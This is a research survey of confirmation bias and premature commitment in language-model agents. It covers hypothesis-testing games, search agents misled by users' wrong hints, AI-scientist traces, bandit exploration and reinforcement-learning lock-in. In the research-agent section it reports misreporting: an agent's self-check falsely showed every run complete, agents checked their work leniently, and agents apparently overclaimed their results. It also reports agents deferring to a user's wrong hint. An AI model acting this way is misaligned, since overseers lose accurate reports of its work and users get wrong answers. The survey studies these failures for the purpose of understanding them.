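Many language-model agents rarely look for evidence against what they believe. Models differ widely, though, and a one-sentence instruction to look for such evidence often helps. *Counter-evidence* is available evidence that opposes the agent's current hypothesis. An agent can fail to find it, find it but not open it, or open it and still reach the wrong conclusion. Only the first two failures can create a self-confirming loop, because in the third the agent already has the evidence and misreads it.

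### Guessing a hidden rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and feel surer. But the rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit that guess, would have exposed the mistake, because the answer would still have been "yes".

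Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game. They call 8, 10, 12 a *compatible test* because it fits the player's current guess, and 1, 2, 3 an *incompatible test* because it doesn't. Each game starts with one triple and a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". Several other rules also fit the starting triple, so the model has to test more triples to identify the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and is told whether it obeys the rule. Each model played 80 games, and another language model judged whether its guesses matched the rule.

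The main measure is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones. A ratio of 0.14 means that about one test in eight is incompatible. In Wason's experiment, people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

Jhaveri and colleagues report results for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with written reasoning before each answer and once without. Success ranged from 6% of games for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven favoured compatible tests, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72.

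Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. This correlation alone doesn't show that incompatible tests caused the success, since a model stuck on a wrong guess may keep proposing triples that fit it. Reasoning also improved success without raising the ratio. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it solved 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### When testing positive cases makes sense

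A player who proposes only compatible tests isn't necessarily making a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues cite the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who pointed out in 1987 that a compatible test can also prove a guess wrong. Suppose the player guesses "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers". The triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no", which shows that the guess is wrong. No incompatible test could show this, because every triple that breaks the guess also breaks the rule.

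So the right kind of test depends on how the guess relates to the truth:

- If the guess is too narrow, only incompatible tests can expose it.
- If the guess is too broad, only compatible tests can.
- If the guess and the rule overlap partly, either kind can.

In the last case, compatible tests are often far more efficient. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover 1% of all triples, and half of the triples that fit the guess also fit the rule. A random triple that fits the guess has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, while one that doesn't fit has a chance of about 1 in 200, because nearly everything outside the guess is also outside the rule. Similarly, a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease does better to examine people who have the suspected cause than people who don't.

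Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the rules in their game are generally broad, as Wason's was, but their examples vary widely. The numbers run from −99 to 100, so "at least one multiple of 3" covers about 70% of triples, while "all prime" covers one in 512. A low ratio therefore indicates a habit that can trap an agent, but whether it does depends on the guess. When the guess is too narrow and the agent proposes only triples that fit it, the game becomes the simplest kind of self-confirming loop. The agent gets truthful answers and reads them correctly, but it never proposes the triples that would correct it.

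### Prompts borrowed from psychology

Experiments that change models' habit give better evidence that it hurts their performance. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* is an instruction to pick one property of the last triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. *Dual-Goal* is an instruction to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX does not. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple that doesn't fit DAX counts as an example of MED rather than as a failure.

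The table shows the share of games solved by the models that reasoned before answering, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests in brackets.

| Model | No extra prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
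| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

The average rose from 42% to 56% over the two prompts. This average excludes the five models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Their average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

Some models also wrote longer reasoning under these prompts, which might have helped by itself. But longer reasoning can't explain all of the gains, because Qwen3-14B gained 24 points with Dual-Goal while writing almost exactly as much per turn as before. More incompatible tests can't explain all of them either, since QwQ-32B gained 9 points with Think-in-Opposites although its ratio hardly changed.

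A prompt works only if someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's output. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, including those from games the models lost, and trained Qwen3 models to produce the same tests without the prompt. A model trained on its own prompted tests did about as well as it had with the prompt. When the 8B model learned from the 32B model's prompted tests, it solved almost three times as many games as before and its ratio more than doubled.

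Part of the improvement carried over to a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The trained models beat the untrained ones but did worse than untrained models given the prompt in that game. In mathematics, the researchers told models when an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, against 33% for the untrained one. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. The mathematics results are weaker evidence about whether models seek counter-evidence, because the models only had to respond when told they were wrong.

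All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Where a wrong hint does harm

In the number game, the model sees the result of every test it makes, but an agent that searches documents has more opportunities to miss evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded where ten agents went wrong. They generated 1,000 small worlds of invented people and events so the agents could not answer from memory. They used 200 of these worlds to test the effect of a wrong hint.

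In one of these worlds, a user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer, and three later ones name Maren Corvane. The agent can make eight calls across two tools. One is a keyword search that returns up to three titles with short snippets, and the other opens a document in full. In half the runs, the user adds that they believe it was Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

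The first three columns of the table show how much the hint reduced each agent's accuracy, how often its searches returned any counter-evidence, and how often it opened any, all in percentage points. A minus sign means an increase. The last column covers only the runs with the hint in which the agent opened counter-evidence, and shows the share in which it still wrongly named the hinted person.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved | Opened | Still followed the hint |
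|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

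The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed at the search stage. Without the hint, 14% of Luna's queries contained the name it suggested. With the hint, 79% did, and the keyword search returned documents about Maren Corvane. Sol never followed the hint in the 66 runs where it opened a document for the other side, so it could use counter-evidence when it had some. The loop was self-confirming because the belief shaped the query, which kept counter-evidence out of the results.

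The experiment doesn't show whether these models preferred supporting evidence or just copied a name from the question into the search box. A search engine that matches meaning as well as words might have returned evidence for both sides. The distinction matters less to an overseer than to a psychologist, because the model misses the same documents either way.

Qwen3-Next usually found counter-evidence but did not open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened it nearly as often with the hint as without it, but with the hint they more often gave the wrong answer afterwards. When GLM-5 opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong candidate in 1% of runs without the hint and 25% with it. More searching would do little to prevent that kind of error.

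The three other Claude models showed no loss, and the margins of error rule out a loss of more than about two points. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth agent, Claude Fable 5, from this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.

### Opening more does not always help

Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the system prompt for six of the models. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen.

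The first instruction raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, almost as much as the hint had lowered it, and Luna's by 30. The second raised Sol's by 21 points and Luna's by 16.5. It probably helped less because an agent that has searched only for Maren Corvane may not have seen a second candidate. The first instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points, and the second had no clear effect on it.

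The first instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, although the model opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. The instruction seems to have changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The study doesn't explain why. An overseer who measured only how often the models opened counter-evidence would have missed GLM-5's improvement and thought MiniMax had improved.

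Even the agents that resisted the hint were influenced by what they saw first. In a separate set of worlds, agents had only three tool calls, and the first page of search results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one about neither. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the first two documents and changed nothing else on the page. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often and Sonnet 5 did so 15 points more often. MiniMax had the largest difference, at 66 points.

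Opus 5's errors came from stopping early. In 142 of the 200 runs with the wrong document first, it never opened the right one, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those. It never gave the wrong answer in the other 58 runs, where it did open the right document. When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. That comparison changes several things, since those agents didn't have to use calls to search for or open documents. But the result fits the idea that the danger is in letting the agent decide when it has seen enough.

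### Confirmation bias or deference to the user?

An agent that follows a user's wrong hint might be protecting its own hypothesis. It might instead be trusting the user or trying to please them, which would make the result a case of sycophancy.

Trusting the user can be reasonable. In the same worlds, a correct hint raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. Since a wrong hint lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, users' hints would leave its average accuracy unchanged if about 59% of them were right. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 show that an agent can avoid this loss by checking the hint.

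Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This did no detectable harm to any model, and GLM-5 became 9.5 points more accurate. The result doesn't show that wrong hints do harm only because agents defer to them, since the two conditions differ in more than who proposed the answer. The worlds are invented, so an agent asked to guess an author can only make up a name. That name is unlikely to appear in the documents, so it is unlikely to lead the agent to the three that support Maren Corvane. A fair test would give the agent the same wrong name each time and vary only whether it came from the user, the agent's own earlier notes or a stranger.

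Another of their experiments varies the source in this way, but for past work instead of a hint. The agents had to follow a chain of four documents to an answer, and in some runs their history already contained ten searches along a different chain that led nowhere. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain. Qwen3-Next switched in every run when it had no history, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant searches and in only 23.5% after ten dead-end searches. Seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after irrelevant searches, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the dead-end work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference to any model. So a record of failed searches can make an agent less likely to switch even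 when the work is described as someone else's.

The number game gives cleaner evidence of confirmation bias in the strict sense, because the model comes up with each guess itself and no user has expressed an opinion it could defer to.

### What scientific agents do with their results

The experiments described so far used short tasks with known answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* covers longer tasks, with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. In one simulated chemistry laboratory, for instance, the agent must identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents, and has only a limited amount of the sample to use.

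The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of *traces*, the written records of runs, and then link related steps. The labels marked where an agent stated a hypothesis, designed a test, gathered evidence or changed its mind. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26% showed an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it, and 7% included several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

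These percentages apply only to the labelled sample, not to all 25,000 runs, and the sample includes only agents that wrote out their reasoning between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled some of its own work, because it was also one of the three models studied, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. On 25 traces that people also labelled, its labels agreed with theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. This suggests the labels are mostly accurate, but 25 traces are too few to show whether the model labelled its own traces more leniently.

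The labels are harder to interpret. The rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent followed a known procedure, and lowest, at 60%, where it had to test hypotheses. If a simulation runs as expected, an agent may have no reason to mention the output again, but the output would still appear in the graph as unused evidence. Likewise, an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The 26% would be more informative alongside the share of traces in which the agent met a refutation. The most informative figure for a self-confirming loop is probably the share of traces with an untested hypothesis, which rose to 63% in the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

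The paper concludes that better *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its prompts, can't fix these failures by themselves. In its statistical model of success, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the language model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the language model expressed its actions, and neither included an instruction to look for counter-evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a one-sentence instruction to do so raised accuracy by up to 40 points, so instructions can matter a great deal on some tasks.

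Stronger support for the paper's conclusion comes from an experiment in which agents started with part of a successful earlier run in their history. In three of the harder fields, including the chemistry laboratory, this example of how to proceed helped only when it contained nearly the whole solution.

### Research agents since July 2026

Newer agents have worked on open research questions, where nobody can mark the counter-evidence in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agent's two sets of results and rejected both.

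These agents accepted evidence against their hypotheses, which looked like the opposite of confirmation bias, but the evidence was weak. They began with ambitious hypotheses that the authors found reasonable, then accepted negative results from small tests that often used made-up data. In one project the agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Like the bandit agent that quits a good option after one bad result, it had no later data on the approaches it had dropped.

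An AI reviewer that could see only the agents' finished drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or "epistemic lock-in". The instructions required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have pushed the agent towards a negative conclusion. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol again produced underpowered experiments, but that agent spent most of its budget moving between hypotheses and had little left to test its best one.

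In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers and set out what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 submissions met every requirement. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work leniently in 58. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on without trying to fix it.

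A check can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In one reported example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one of the settings. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and took the list of expected experiments from the first program. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned experiments had never started, and the agent relied on the same check in later reviews. A list taken from the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

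The strongest agents in this study were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's submissions passed the integrity conditions, which cover problems such as invented results, in 11 of 15 cases, but GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge. It is less clear how far the findings on self-checking apply to these two agents. Lee and colleagues say the 64 runs span all nine agents, but they drew them from 105 submissions, which is the number seven agents would have produced at 15 each.

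Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested still newer models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) graded six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

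An agent could keep a mistaken belief by relying on its first attempt, but Hong graded finished work and did not count how often the models looked for counter-evidence. Neither Jhaveri and colleagues nor Xiao and Yu tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unknown whether a wrong hint would still steer these models' searches.

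## Do agents commit too early, and does training make it worse?

Many language-model agents settle on one option after a few tries, sometimes the wrong one. Training on rewards has raised their average performance, but in one study it also raised the share of runs in which the agent permanently abandoned the best option.

### Choosing between two helpers

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass simple arithmetic problems, such as 24 × 3, to one of two helpers. Helper A answered correctly 60% of the time and helper B 50%, but the model didn't know this. Before each of its 50 choices, the model saw how often it had asked each helper and how often that helper had been right. The prompt also included a note that a helper with very few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers ran 30 such games and tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and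 GPT-5.

An upper-confidence rule, which gives a bonus to options it has tried less, mostly chose A but kept checking B. The language models instead asked A almost every time in some runs and hardly at all in others, where they had settled on the worse helper within the first few rounds.

With helpers this similar, choosing the worse one isn't always a sign of bad judgement. Even an agent that asked each helper 25 times would see B do at least as well as A in about 28% of runs, and choosing the worse helper means only one fewer correct answer per ten questions. Bad judgement is easier to identify where the helpers differed more. Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to A even when A was right 10% of the time and B 50%. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often stuck with one helper.

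In a follow-up where the two helpers had success rates of 60% and 40%, the researchers counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who chose the helper | Runs locked onto the worse helper |
|---|---|
| Qwen with the ordinary prompt | 50% |
| Qwen, given the upper-confidence formula | 23% |
| Qwen, given scores that a calculator had worked out | 0% |
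| The upper-confidence rule alone | 0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen did no better by this measure than if it had chosen a helper by coin toss at the start and kept it throughout. It used the scores well when it had them, but could not reliably work them out for itself.

Some older models fail for a more basic reason, which is that they can't reliably tell from past results which option has done best. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) showed models a full record of results for five options and asked which had the best average. GPT-5-mini was always right, while GPT-4 was often wrong, especially with long records. But the delegation prompt stated each helper's success rate, so misreading the record can't explain much of the lock-in there. The models more likely explored too little.

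### Does it help to tell a model to explore?

Choi and colleagues also tested groups of models that consult one another. In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received a different passage, and only two of the passages contained the evidence needed to answer the question. Over five rounds, each copy chose another copy to consult and then revised its own answer. Different copies received the evidence from question to question, so there was no reason to keep consulting the same one.

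The copies often did so even though their prompt told them to balance exploration and exploitation. Their *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not always making the best choice, was higher than if they had chosen partners at random.

The researchers' remedy, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), takes the choice of partner away from the language model. For each possible partner it calculates

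score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty of the prediction

and picks the partner with the highest score. The prediction uses the partner's past results, how much its answer differs from the agent's own and from the rest of the group's, and the round number. The number α sets how strongly MACE favours partners it knows little about. With α = 0.1 it was nearly greedy and did worse than random choice. MACE learns by comparing answers with the correct ones, so it needs practice tasks that someone can mark.

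In a second test, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B consulted one another on hard science and mathematics questions. MACE learned on the first half of the questions and stayed fixed for the second half. The table shows the four models' average accuracy after the last round.

| Questions | MACE | Models told to explore | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, first half | 54% | 43% | 47% |
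| Science, second half | 58% | 46% | 44% |
| Mathematics, first half | 65% | 62% | 56% |
| Mathematics, second half | 68% | 60% | 58% |

MACE did best throughout, but models told to explore beat random choice in three of the four rows, so whether they do worse than random depends on the task. They did worse on the test with scattered passages and on a similar test with other questions, where they got 12% of answers exactly right, against 16% with random partners.

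On the science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions, which Choi and colleagues describe as sticking to an apparently arbitrary early favourite. Qwen may well have been the best partner available, since its starting accuracy was 35%, against 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral, but GPT-5 had not consulted the others enough to know whether it was.

When all four partners were fairly strong, MACE and prompting led to similar regret. Committing early adds little regret if the options are about equally good.

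Prompts have worked better on some simpler tasks. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, compared two instructions for bandit problems. One told models to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" (an arm is one of the options), and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". The second wording led to lower regret, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models tested. With that prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as standard exploration algorithms when two options' success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20. The first two helpers in the delegation experiment differed by only 10. A prompt may get a model to try more options without getting it to test similar ones for long enough to tell them apart.

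### Newer models

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested more recent models on a simulated laboratory search. The agent has 60 measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000, each represented by a four-letter code. Measurements are slightly noisy, so the agent must choose between trying a new variant and remeasuring an earlier one. Most variants don't work at all, and the simulation rejects orders for them.

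On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% this way, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner based on a single measurement. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the simpler of the two scripts found.

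Repeating did much more harm on data from a real protein. DeepSeek tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and its final choice scored 0.84. The best candidate scores 8.76, and the simpler script's choice scored 6.09. GPT-6.1 Sol's choice scored 6.36, which is not clearly better than the script's.

The three models that repeated most seem to have done so because they couldn't come up with new candidates. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, all three repeated less, and on the real protein the list closed most of the gap between the script and two of them, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A running summary of past results changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. The problem in the delegation experiment was different, because the model could see both options and neglected one. A bonus for trying new options would not help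 an agent that can't come up with any.

These agents had no tools and no memory beyond the record in each prompt, so an agent with tools or more memory might do better. Results also vary by task for the same model. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which gives language models tasks from laboratory studies of rodents, Claude Opus 4.7 solved a multi-arm maze every time, while the best open-weight model solved it 10% of the time. Opus 4.7 seems able to search systematically when it has a small, fixed set of places to look.

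### Suffix failure before and after training

Average reward can hide early commitment, so researchers also count *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent never chooses the best option after a given step. *DORA Explorer* (2026) sets that step halfway through the run.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. They trained it on bandit problems with five options and 50 steps, then tested it in 64 runs of 300 steps. They trained some versions by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model's choices more likely if they led to reward, and another by having it imitate demonstrations of the upper-confidence rule.

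| Agent | Average reward per step | Steps on the best option | Suffix failures after step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with the actual payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching the upper-confidence rule | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| Upper-confidence rule | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
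| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

The model rewarded for matching the upper-confidence rule averaged 0.26 more per step than the untrained model, which lowers its regret by about 78 over 300 steps. It also had the most suffix failures of any trained model, with six in 64 runs (9.4%). These counts are small, but six failures compared with none in the untrained model is unlikely to be chance. The three or four failures in the other trained models could be.

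Average reward and suffix failures can rise together because trained and untrained models lose reward in different ways. The untrained model kept switching, so it never permanently abandoned the best option, but it used more than a third of its steps on worse ones. Suppose a trained model chooses the best option 95% of the time in nine runs out of ten and never in the tenth. It would still average about 86%, compared with the untrained model's 63%. Chen and colleagues found this kind of split, with trained models choosing the best option either almost always or very rarely.

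A low rate of suffix failures therefore does not by itself show skill, since an agent that chose at random would almost never have one. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the agent will be used. An overseer running thousands of short, independent tasks might accept a few stuck runs. A one-in-ten chance of settling on the wrong method matters much more if a single agent will work for a year.

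The trained model's written reasoning helps explain why it gave up on options. The upper-confidence rule that served as its teacher scores an option by

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of steps so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that option. While the agent ignores an option, *t* keeps growing and *n* doesn't, so the bonus slowly rises until the option gets another chance. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model used a different bonus, based on √(ln(*n* + 1) / *n*), which stays the same for as long as the agent ignores the option.

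Say an option's only result so far is −0.2, and its best rival has a score of 0.8. Under the teacher's rule, the neglected option's score passes 0.8 at step 55. Under the trained model's version, with the same factor of 0.5, the score stays at 0.22 until the agent tries the option again, which happens only if the rival's score falls that low. The trained model often miscalculated, so it didn't follow its formula exactly, but when it departed from the formula, it chose the option with the best average more than 86% of the time.

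Training encouraged this shortcut. The teacher picked the option with the best average in 83% of the first 50 steps, so a model could earn most of the imitation reward by always doing the same. The teacher explored too rarely for the model to learn much from those steps.

A second study seems to show the opposite effect. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 models on rewards and found that they explored more. Before training, with ten options and 50 steps, the smallest model tried only 40% of the options and the two larger ones tried 65%. After training, the smallest model's share rose by about 12 percentage points, and its regret was lower.

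Two differences probably explain the disagreement. Before training, the smallest Gemma model copied whichever action appeared most often in its history, so training had a harmful tendency to correct, whereas the Qwen model already switched often. The studies also measured different things. Schmied and colleagues counted how many options the agent tried at least once. If an agent tried every option and then permanently dropped the best one after a bad first result, they would count that as full exploration, while Chen and colleagues would count it as a suffix failure.

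### The loop inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has a loop of its own, because a model learns only from the actions it takes during training. In the simplest case, the model gives each action *a* a score θ_*a* and chooses it with probability

π(*a*) = *e*^(θ_*a*) / Σ_*b* *e*^(θ_*b*)

This is called a *softmax* policy. If action *a* earns *r*(*a*) on average, the policy's average reward is *J* = Σ_*b* π(*b*)*r*(*b*). Training adjusts each score in proportion to how much raising it would raise *J*. A small increase in θ_*a* raises π(*a*) at a rate of π(*a*)(1 − π(*a*)) and lowers every other π(*b*) at a rate of π(*a*)π(*b*). Adding up the effects on *J* gives

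∂*J*/∂θ_*a* = π(*a*)(*r*(*a*) − *J*)

The expected adjustment therefore depends both on how much better the action is than average and on how often the model already takes it.

Suppose a model can use three methods on a task. An excellent method earns 1, but the model uses it only 0.1% of the time, so π(*a*) = 0.001. A mediocre method earns 0.5 and accounts for 80% of attempts, and a useless one earns 0 and accounts for the remaining 19.9%. The average reward is 0.401. The adjustments are

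- excellent method: 0.001 × (1 − 0.401) ≈ 0.0006
- mediocre method: 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.401) ≈ 0.079
- useless method: 0.199 × (0 − 0.401) ≈ −0.080

The mediocre method's score rises 132 times as much as the excellent one's. If the trainer adds these amounts to the scores, the mediocre method's share grows from 80% to 82%. The excellent method's share falls from 0.1% to 0.095%, even though its score also rose, because the mediocre method's score rose far more.

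The excellent method recovers slowly once the useless one has gone. If it has a 0.1% share when its only remaining competitor is the mediocre method, it needs about 1,000 updates of the same kind to reach 50%, and half of those are needed just to get from 0.1% to 0.2%. Starting from 10%, it would need about 13. With two actions, the adjustment is π(1 − π) times the difference in reward, which has the same form as the drift in the patrol urn.

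So the formula predicts slow learning rather than a permanent trap, but a real training run may end before the agent learns the better method. Real runs also estimate these adjustments from samples. In a batch of 64 attempts, the excellent method has only a 6% chance of appearing even once, and a batch without it contains no evidence of how good it is.

The research group Geodesic describes such effects as "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how much the result of training depends on the model's starting point. But in another simple model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training lets an initially rare behaviour become dominant. That behaviour is reasoning about how to get reward, and it presumably spreads because it works on many different tasks.

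In a real language model, actions share the same network instead of having separate scores, so rewarding one behaviour can make similar ones more likely. A rare method may therefore become more likely when a common method that resembles it is rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on actual training runs.

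### What trainers have tried

A trainer can give the model **demonstrations** of good exploration, so that it doesn't have to discover how to explore through its own rewards. Jhaveri and colleagues' training on incompatible tests works in a similar way. After training on 32,000 demonstration runs, Schmied and colleagues' smallest model had about the same regret as the upper-confidence rule it imitated. Demonstrations also worked in Chen and colleagues' study, but a model that had learned from payoffs of 0 and 1 miscalculated when payoffs were negative, and then often didn't act on its calculations.

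Knowing the method isn't enough either. When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to work through the upper-confidence rule, 87% of its calculations identified the right option. Even after a correct calculation, the model chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues added an exploration bonus of 1 to the reward whenever the model tried an option for the first time in a run. This raised the share of options tried from 50% to 70% and reduced regret compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Having the agent try every option once before making its own choices was even simpler and worked best. With that start, the largest Gemma model nearly matched the upper-confidence rule.

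Both methods encourage the agent to try each option once, but neither gives it a reason to return to the best option if that option happens to fail the first time, so they may do little about suffix failures. They also require a list of the options, which an agent doing open-ended research doesn't have.

Trainers can also preserve randomness by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the action's reward. Every action the original model could have taken therefore keeps a probability above zero.

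The penalty also holds back good actions that start out rare. If the excellent method started at 0.1% with the mediocre method as its only rival, its share would rise to 13% with β = 0.1, however long training lasted, and to 96% with β = 0.05. Schmied and colleagues used such a penalty and Chen and colleagues didn't, but their studies differ in too many other ways to show whether it prevented lock-in. Schmied and colleagues also tried several methods, including making the agent act at random some of the time, whose effects on exploration varied with the size of the model.

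**Leaving exploration to an algorithm.** Some researchers avoid the training problem by having ordinary software or a fixed procedure decide when to explore, as MACE does. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides an algorithm related to Thompson sampling among three language models. One proposes a guess about how the world works that fits the evidence so far, a second acts as if the guess were true, and a third updates a written summary of what remains uncertain. In the word game Wordle, the guess is a possible target word.

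This procedure explored better than earlier designs for language-model agents on several tasks, but its results still depended on the underlying model. In one task with random outcomes, it kept losing reward at a steady rate with GPT-4o but matched the standard algorithm with the more capable o1-mini. Its performance got worse as the number of situations and actions grew, because the models planned poorly when outcomes were random.

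## How does stored memory carry a mistake from one task to the next?

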